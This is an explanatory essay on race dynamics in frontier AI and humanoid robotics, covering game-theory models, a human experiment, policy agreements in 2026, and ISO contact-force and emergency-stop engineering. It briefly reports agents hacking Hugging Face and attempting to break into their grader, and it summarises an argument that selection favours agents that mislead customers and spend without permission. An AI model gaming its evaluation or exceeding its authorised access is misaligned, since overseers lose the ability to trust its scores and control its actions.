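These assumptions fit reasoning much better than bodies. The first developer to build an AI that can improve itself might get far ahead of everyone else. A company that builds the strongest robot gets some orders from building sites, while its competitors keep selling cheaper ones. Robot makers have so far competed mostly on price, which if anything discourages them from adding strength that few customers need.

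The model has no option to leave the technology alone, so it can't show that competition makes anyone build it, but the option is easy to add. Suppose the best safety level anyone can achieve this year is 0.4, and a developer values a world without the technology at 0.5. With no rival, the developer waits. If a rival with the same safety level is about to build, and *e* is 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The developer then builds first if it can, although it expects a 60% chance of disaster and would have preferred that nobody build.

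Anthropic's reason for existing is similar in form, though its chief executive, Amodei, is far less pessimistic. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months. If a common rule set the share of computing power that each company could spend on making its models more capable, and set it at the level best for the three jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

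Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%. A company in the model has two selfish reasons to go faster than the common rule would allow. It wants to beat the others to the prize, and it bears only part of the harm its speed may cause. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk when the full-speed danger is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

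This result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to do this. In the model, only the contest can explain why they would go so fast despite such danger, but a real company that thought the danger was small might go just as fast without a rival. The model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for establishing how much competition speeds up real companies.

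In one of those comparisons, a single company adopts the safer pace. Its two rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan's model and Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model seem to disagree about openness. Gan calculates that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. In the 2013 model, equal capability is the worst case, because *D* is 0 and so *s* is 0. The results differ because either of two equal teams in the 2013 model can still pull ahead by cutting safety, while in Gan's model nobody can pull ahead because everyone gets each advance immediately. Real companies publish late and keep some findings secret, so more openness could either slow them down or lead them to cut safety.

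### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Whether a race between states can be stopped depends on what each side most wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise of restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best, but will race if it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma.

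The difference can come down to a single number. These illustrative payoffs for one state describe a trust dilemma.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If the other state holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half, so inspections that raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would be enough to stop the race. If the 3 were a 5, making winning alone the best outcome, racing would be worth 4*p* + 1, which is more than 4*p* for any *p*. Inspections then couldn't help unless they came with penalties.

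Katzke and Futerman argue for the lower number by starting from a claim made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, it would threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents, and China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. An AI that could overpower a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its own country if it got out of control. If it stayed under control, the people controlling it might no longer need to answer to voters.

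This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the premise about military advantage and takes those dangers seriously, but many leaders don't. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," Donald Trump said in September, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A president who expects to win and stay in control has a 5 in the table.

The case for inspections has also weakened. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, but in 2026 the most advanced systems come from companies that sell AI to the public, and the same chips serve customers and train new models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. They also think that China doesn't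 yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they're right, American fear of a Chinese project could help push China to start one.

Companies may face a trust dilemma too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each pause, race or choose any speed in between. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, so the same two firms could end up doing either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience among firms each make restraint easier to sustain. But racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can.

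### Do people behave this way?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put volunteers in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

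Among 338 participants, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. A person's general attitude to risk did not predict how they played. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%.

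The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Every participant had an opponent, so the results can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, while an AI disaster could hurt everybody. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models play a similar game with more extreme policies than people do, which could matter if developers hand more of their decisions to AI.

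Experts worry about developers racing each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, revising their answers after seeing each other's anonymous reasons. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that, if organisations carried on as usual, competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

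The two thresholds are very different, since a bad cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The estimates are also averages of opinion, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. The experts were fairly optimistic about pragmatic precautions, however, and competitive dynamics was not among the five risks they still put above 10% once organisations had taken them.

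### Selection among AI systems

Competition might also affect which AI systems spread, even if no developer sets out to build a reckless one. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argued this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and he argues that AI will have all three. Developers make many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and the systems that do best for their users get copied most.

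Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems with fewer restraints. Suppose one company's sales agent never misleads a customer and asks permission before it spends money, while a competitor's agent does whatever closes the sale. If the competitor grows faster, more firms will use agents like the competitor's, and the first company will have to do the same or shrink.

Even a small advantage can make unrestrained agents the majority if it lasts. If they start as 1% of all agents and their number grows 10% a month relative to the rest, they make up about half of all agents after four years and about 90% after six. If fines and lost contracts instead made their number fall 10% a month relative to the rest, they would never become common.

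So the argument depends on what people reward. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which are much less dangerous to their owners, by keeping the tame ones. But breeders could see which animals bit, while a firm often can't see how its agent got a result. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. According to Amodei, they also tried to break into the "grader" that evaluated their work. If nobody had noticed, a developer who kept the agents with the best scores would have selected for that behaviour.

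Amodei believes that competition can also make developers more cautious, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that recruits can see and care about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as compete on safety.

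### Does a strong incentive mean that somebody will build it?

If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would refuse would be about 35%. This is why many people infer from a strong incentive that somebody will build such a system. But the refusals may not be independent, because a law or a shared moral objection can lead all the developers to refuse together.

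*Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Katja Grace, lists valuable technologies that people slowed or gave up, including human cloning, genetic engineering of people, gene drives, nuclear power, and some vaccine trials. Grace uses the list to argue against the view that economic pressure makes technology unstoppable.

Human cloning is one of the clearest cases of restraint. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, yet no one has credibly reported cloning a person. Many countries ban it, but no binding world treaty does. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, which many members opposed. In the United States, no federal law forbids it outright. Most of the restraint seems to come from scientists' and doctors' revulsion, along with the near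 certainty that a clinic that tried it would be ruined.

Gene editing is a similar case. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. He broke the norm against creating gene-edited babies, but no industry followed him.

Restraint is much easier with cloning than with AI. Few people want a clone, and a government that hoped to gain from one would have to wait about 20 years for the child to be useful. Cloning was also obviously dangerous to an identifiable child, since Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. AI is immediately useful to almost everybody, and the people it harms may be far from those who profit. Cloning most resembles general superintelligence, which nobody depends on yet, and least resembles better versions of products that people already use.

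The pause in research on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is a closer precedent for slowing AI. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists mostly complied. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. By 1982 American patients could buy insulin made with the technique.

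The Asilomar pause lasted less than a year, and the participants lost little by it. Most of them depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules, and nobody yet had a product to protect. Anthropic, by contrast, already takes in billions of dollars a quarter from its products. Asilomar suggests that competing researchers can stop for a while when they all see the same danger, but it doesn't show that they would after investors have paid for the data centres.

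Biological weapons are a good test of restraint between hostile states. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banned such weapons three years later. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, so other countries could not be sure who was complying. The United States still did not restart its programme, largely because it already had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the next war would find it much harder to hold back without proof that its rivals were doing the same.

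Developers therefore sometimes decline to develop a valuable technology, and a strong incentive is not enough to predict that they will build it. But in these cases, restraint lasted mostly where few people wanted the technology or where they had an adequate substitute. Demand for AI reasoning is large and growing, and systems that only advise would meet just part of it.

### Restraint at the end of 2026

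In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement along with tens of thousands of others, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The ban would cover AI that outperforms everyone at essentially all mental tasks, so it would still allow a system that is superhuman only at mathematics.

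Microsoft has gone further than most companies in putting control ahead of capability, at least in its stated policy. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code bars them from resisting correction or shutdown, setting their own goals, or going beyond the task that a person has authorised, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes a promise to build something safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability".

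That sentence directly commits Microsoft to resisting race dynamics, but the company has not yet given anything up to keep the commitment. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft was not yet using the code in training and plans to start in 2027. The code also allows superhuman reasoning as long as people stay in charge, and Microsoft still wants to build what it calls "humanist superintelligence".

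Two weeks later, on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, and the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan calculates that without such a limit it would not slow the race, because each company would gain just as much as before from going faster, though the audits could still make development safer.

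Amodei's September essay called for slower progress. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then speed limits that companies in democracies would agree on with government help, then coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. In November he also called for laws that would include a limit on how fast AI builds its own successors. He still considers an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

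It helps that the leading developer is the one asking for a slowdown. It risks being overtaken if it slows down alone, but if it persuades everyone to slow down, it keeps its lead and gets more safety as well. Rivals could therefore reasonably ask whether the agreement would serve safety or just keep them behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning and objects to letting the industry police itself.

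Rivals responded well in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, developers would still build the superhuman systems but delay releasing them.

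Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei notes that the White House has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards trust between the two countries.

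Britain wants a wider agreement, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. The guardrails don't limit how capable a system may be. A developer could respect all four and still build AI that reasons better than anyone, if people could control it. Britain's AI Security Institute says there is no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems, so a strict reading of the first guardrail might rule out some of those systems.

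Burnham hopes that leaders will sign at a summit in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He would also need the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as reported in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

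## Does safety argue for stronger machines or weaker ones?

The White House accord and Britain's proposed compact cover how AI systems behave and who checks them. Robot makers must also follow older rules that limit how hard a machine may hit someone. These rules give them a reason to build robots that are light, slow or weak. But safety can also be a reason to build a stronger robot, when the alternative is sending a person into a collapsing building. A developer's choice therefore depends a lot on whether people will be near the machine while it works.

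### Where strength protects people

Noble Machines, a Californian company, is developing a two-legged robot for construction sites, factories and mines. Its chief executive, Wei Ding, says working close to toxic chemicals or inches from heavy machinery is very dangerous for people. The company argues that putting a robot there instead can be the greatest safety feature, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

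The safety benefit of replacing a worker with a robot depends on the job. In the United States, logging kills about 100 of every 100,000 full-time workers a year, while the average job kills about 3.5. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, replacing a logger removes a risk worth about $13,000 a year, while replacing an average worker removes one worth only about $450. Much of this benefit goes to the worker and the worker's family, but the employer saves on insurance and on the extra pay that dangerous jobs often require.

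Using robots for dangerous jobs is a reason to make them strong only if those jobs need strength. Felling and moving trees takes strength, but reading a gauge in a room full of chlorine doesn't. Durability matters in both cases, because someone may have to go into danger to fetch a robot that has broken down.

Rescue is a clearer case for strength. Unitree has suggested using its H2-X in emergencies, for example to lift vehicles. Raising the front of a 1,500-kilogram car means lifting several hundred kilograms, more than almost anyone can manage alone. Fire crews already do this with hydraulic jacks and inflatable bags, so a strong robot would help most where it is too dangerous for the crew to go. But it would have to use that strength while touching an injured person, a situation that safety rules are designed above all to prevent.

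Safety can also require spare capacity. If a knee has two motors and either can hold the robot up, the robot can lose one without falling on a bystander. Suppose each motor fails on 1% of the occasions when the robot needs it. If the failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.01% of occasions. But one fault, such as overheating, can disable both. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), engineers at Siemens, uses a cautious estimate for safety equipment that a tenth of failures have a shared cause. Both motors would then fail on about 0.11% of occasions. That is about a ninth as often as a single motor, but the second motor adds weight, so the robot hits harder if it does fall.

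### More capable AI as a defence against AI

A similar argument applies to reasoning. If criminals or hostile states will have AI that can find software flaws, banks and hospitals need AI that finds them first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined when this works. In their models, growing investment on both sides at first helps attackers and later helps defenders. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find a share *x* of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use about 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*). That is about one flaw if both find 1%, and 25 if both find half.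 If both find 99.9%, the average is 0.1, so the attacker usually has none.

In the example, a defender can fix a flaw as soon as it finds one, but a real hospital may run old software for years after a fix is available. Biology is worse for the defender, because nobody can make people immune overnight. An AI might help someone design a virus in days, but a vaccine needs testing, factories and billions of injections.

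Another objection is that the defending AI could itself become dangerous. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant to avoid this, but it might still need to be very capable, since it has to foresee harm in a capable agent's plans.

Defence is a good reason to give defenders early access to the best existing models. It is a weaker reason to build the next model, because nobody has to defend against a system that doesn't exist. A developer who cites defence to justify building must also argue that a rival will build the system anyway, and rivals can argue the same about that developer.

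### How hard may a robot hit someone?

A contact-force limit is the largest force or pressure that a safety standard lets a robot exert on a part of the human body. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025 it copied those limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

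The limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits therefore mark the start of pain, which usually comes well before injury. For a contact of less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force it allows for a sustained one.

A robot can control its speed before a collision but not the force of the impact, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring is the person's tissue, with stiffness *k*. One mass is the robot's effective mass, *m*ᵣ, which is the mass a person would feel behind the part that hits them. If a robot's hand hits someone, the arm is pushing from behind, so the effective mass is more than the mass of the hand. ISO's simple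 rule estimates this as half the mass of all the moving parts plus the load. The other mass, *m*ₕ, is the effective mass of the body part that is hit.

These combine into the reduced mass,

*m* = (*m*ᵣ × *m*ₕ) / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).

If the robot arrives at speed *v*, the tissue is most compressed at the moment when the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. By then, ½*mv*² of the robot's energy has gone into the tissue. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting these equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

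*v* = *F* / √(*mk*).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists ISO's values for a chest as a sustained limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. For a brief contact, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons. If the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, *m* is 8 kilograms and the speed limit is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second.

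A standard H2 weighs about 70 kilograms, according to Free Press Journal. If its whole body is moving and it carries nothing, its effective mass under ISO's rule is 35 kilograms, and the limit drops to 0.41 metres per second. The table applies the same formula to other contacts. For a trapped body part, which can't recoil, *m* is the robot's effective mass.

| Contact | Force limit used | Speed limit, effective robot mass 10 kg | Speed limit, effective robot mass 35 kg |
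|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.36 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| Chest, trapped against a wall | 140 N | 0.28 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Face, free to move, at the sustained limit | 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

People walk at about 1.4 metres per second. A 70-kilogram humanoid that might bump into someone's chest would have to move at less than a third of that speed, so a 20-metre trip would take 49 seconds instead of 14. If it spends most of its day carrying things, its output falls by more than half, and it takes much longer to pay for itself. A buyer who wants it to move faster has to keep people out of its way.

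The formula includes the robot's weight but not the strength of its motors, though stronger machines are usually heavier. Extra weight lowers the speed limit by less and less as the robot gets heavier. For a chest that is free to move, the limit never falls below 0.28 metres per second, because when the robot is very heavy, the chest's 40 kilograms determine the result. However, a very heavy robot still has most of its energy after the blow, and Zanella and colleagues warn that this can cause further motion and harm.

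A robot's strength matters directly when it traps a person. The limit for sustained force on the chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. A robot that can lift a 20-kilogram box can exert more force than that, so it has to sense the contact and stop pushing. By this standard, even a robot of ordinary human strength is too strong to work near people without reliable sensors.

Designers can raise the speed limit without making the robot weaker. Padding as soft as the chest would halve the overall stiffness, raising the limit for the 70-kilogram robot from 0.41 to 0.58 metres per second. Rounded surfaces spread the force over a larger area. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose control software that makes a robot arm yield to a push as a lighter arm would. In their simulations, this let arms move faster within ISO's limits. Unlike padding, the software stops protecting people if it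 fails or the computer crashes.

The numbers are less certain than they look in the formula. ISO expects the limits to change and applies them only to industrial robots. Zanella and colleagues report experiments in which the rule for effective mass was often too cautious but sometimes not cautious enough. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, while homes also contain toddlers and frail old people.

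### What happens when someone presses stop?

Most factory robots have an emergency stop as a last resort. Pressing it cuts the power and locks the joints with brakes, so the arm stays where it is, whereas a two-legged robot falls over without power.

A robot "can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva, of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the Wall Street Journal. The energy of a fall is mass times gravity times height. For a 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, that is 70 × 9.8 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. Some humanoids now weigh almost 90 kilograms. The tissue of the chest stores only about 1.6 joules at ISO's limit for a brief contact. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor and the robot's own frame, but if a hundredth of the 620 joules went into someone's chest, it would be almost four times that limit.

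Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap, because the usual standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. To locate the gap, they had a small humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, pick up and put down a one-inch cube in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. They built a safety system around the cell from certified parts. If a person crossed a curtain of light beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stand still.

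In a comparable Siemens emergency stop, the parts that detect the problem and decide to stop have a combined rate of about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Two switches then cut the power, and engineers can estimate how often those fail too. The last step of the humanoid's stop instead relies on balancing software on an ordinary computer, for which the engineers could not establish a failure rate. Making the rest of the system reliable is therefore not enough to make the whole stop certifiable.

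The problem is worst in the middle of a step, when the robot may be unable to stop without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts during operation whether the robot could survive an emergency stop at that moment. Its developers tried it on a real G1. Ding and colleagues point out that such a monitor gives a probability rather than a guarantee that a safety inspector could certify.

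The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses. When someone presses Digit's emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot can halt without falling, as heise online reports in *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This helps in ordinary emergencies, but not when the fault is in the motors or the balancing software.

Safety also gives developers a reason to make joints durable. A wheeled robot stops if its motor burns out, but a humanoid whose knee fails may fall on someone. Suppose a company runs 1,000 humanoids for 4,000 hours a year each, and joint failures make each one fall once every 5,000 hours on average. The company would have 800 falls a year, and joints that last ten times as long would cut that to 80. A developer who wants to sell humanoids for use near people may therefore need much more durable joints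 than the cost of a robot-hour alone would justify.

### Designs that limit the danger

When Elon Musk announced the Tesla Bot, later called Optimus, in August 2021, he presented weakness as a safety feature. He said Tesla was designing the robot so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it" (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Bot Prototype Coming In 2022 To Rid Us Of Boring Work*). It would weigh 57 kilograms and move at no more than 8 kilometres an hour.

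The planned robot was not especially weak, however. Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*, reports that it would carry 20 kilograms and lift 68, which is more than many people can lift. Its top speed would be about 2.2 metres per second, a gentle jog that most adults could outrun, but that is about five times the speed limit for a robot of that weight hitting the chest of someone who is not pinned in place.

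It is unclear whether Tesla still stands by its promise that people can overpower Optimus. None of the fixes that Musk wanted in October 2026 before selling the robot would limit its strength. Such a promise becomes harder to keep as customers ask for robots that can do heavier work. A robot that an adult can overpower may also still be too strong for a child.

The company 1X has focused on keeping its household robot NEO light. According to the company's October 2025 launch figures, NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and can lift about 70. It has a soft outer body, and its motors pull on tendons instead of driving heavy gears in each joint. With an effective mass of 15 kilograms, its allowed speed against a free chest would be 0.54 metres per second, even without counting the padding. A fall from the height in the earlier example would release about 265 joules, less than half the figure for the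 70-kilogram robot. So a light robot can be strong and still do less damage when it bumps into someone, although it needs good control of its grip.

Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate puts its robots' battery and electronics in a wheeled base, where the low weight keeps them upright. Cobot's robots also use wheels, and they push hospital carts or sort parts at walking speed, without a crushing grip. "We're not trying to crush watermelons or anything," its chief executive, Brad Porter, said. A hospital cart takes little force to push, so the safer design is almost as useful to the customer in this case.

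Neura Robotics, a German company, keeps the legs but tries to control the fall. Its founder, David Reger, says that if a joint stops responding, the company's 80-kilogram 4NE1 robot will try to regain its balance and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself like a building in a demolition. That should reduce the area in which it can hurt someone, but a person holding the robot's hand would still be within that area.

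Agility's approach to safety is to make robots that detect people. Before the company introduced its latest model, its robots worked behind Plexiglas at an auto-parts factory. *Safety in motion*, from Tech Briefs, reports that Melonie Wise, then a senior executive at Agility, said there were no "cooperatively safe" humanoids. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility explains that a cooperatively safe robot must distinguish a person from a stone pillar and then act, for example by powering off parts of itself.

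*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, moves aside, stops or kneels when a person comes near. Kneeling helps because the robot then has less far to fall. If the 70-kilogram robot lowered its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 metres, the energy of a fall would drop from 620 to about 275 joules.

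Digit 5 can still lift 23 kilograms repeatedly. Agility relies on better perception for safety rather than giving up useful strength. Safety then becomes a reason to combine a strong body with more capable software, which is the opposite of what Musk promised in 2021. This approach also depends on the robot noticing almost everyone. If a robot meets people 100 times a day and fails to notice 0.1% of them, it misses someone about every ten days. Most of those misses would be harmless, but a company with 1,000 robots would have 100 of them a day.

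Unitree relies more on people to take precautions. It advises onlookers to stay two to three metres from the H2-X, according to Interesting Engineering, as cited by Free Press Journal. The standard H2 is 1.8 metres tall, so a falling robot couldn't reach anyone at roughly that distance. Keeping that distance is easy on a stage but harder in a home, because a circle with a three-metre radius covers 28 square metres, more than many living rooms.

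### What the rules cover so far

In a report on humanoid standards, the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards assume a machine that is bolted down or stays upright by itself. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety and that much less work addresses standards.

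ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Its committee is still reviewing the draft, and ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, according to the Wall Street Journal. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, with a start date of January 2026.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it leaves out household robots. It also doesn't cover hazards from underground use, nuclear sites, corrosive or explosive surroundings, or loads such as molten metal and acid. These are some of the conditions in which the safety argument for strong robots is best, because a person would be in serious danger. A company that sends a humanoid into a mine will therefore have to work out some of the safety case itself.

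Household robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which ISO is revising after 12 years. The proposed update covers how to identify hazards and assess risks but contains no limits or test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a problem. A home robot may work around children all day, yet its maker could follow the standard without meeting any particular limit on force.

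Standards are usually voluntary, but following them can help a maker meet legal requirements. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. A maker who follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Until such a standard exists for balancing robots, each maker has to find another way to show that its design is safe.

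The regulation also requires an independent body to assess certain machines whose safety functions use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. A robot that uses a neural network to decide when to stop for people might need this assessment. It is less clear whether it would still need one if the network stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

Neither the regulation nor the ISO limits forbid strong robots. A car factory can still buy a robot strong enough to break a person's ribs, as long as it puts the robot behind a fence. The rules make strong robots more expensive to use near people than in areas where nobody goes.

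### Who pays for the harm?

Robot makers say they don't know of anyone seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. But on 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

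Gruendel alleges that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. The skull allegation concerns tests of Figure 02, the model that worked at BMW, according to the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. He also says that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had shown to two prospective investors, the same month it closed a large investment round. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court, as Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. There appears to be no public ruling or settlement as of early December 2026.

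Breaking a skull usually takes a few thousand newtons, while ISO's limit for sustained force on the forehead is 130 newtons. If the allegation about force is true, the robot's force was at least twenty times what the standard would allow near people. That alone wouldn't make the robot unlawful to build, since many industrial robots are far stronger. The important question would be whether Figure planned to sell it for homes without enough protection. Even without an injury, the case gives other makers a reason to take internal warnings about strength seriously, because a safety engineer's report could be shown to a jury.

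An injury would be easier to trace. If a robot falls on a worker, there is a victim, a machine with a serial number and probably a video. Suppose a company has 100,000 robots in use, one in 10,000 seriously injures someone each year, and each case costs the company $5 million. It would pay $50 million a year, or $500 per robot. The company would then have a financial reason to adopt any design that prevented these injuries for less than $500 per robot per year, which might well include padding, lighter arms or a lower top speed.

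Liability for ordinary harms such as injury and property damage restrains software developers too. European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new product liability directive into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people harmed in these ways by a defect claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. A faulty medical program could therefore cost its developer as much as a faulty robot arm.

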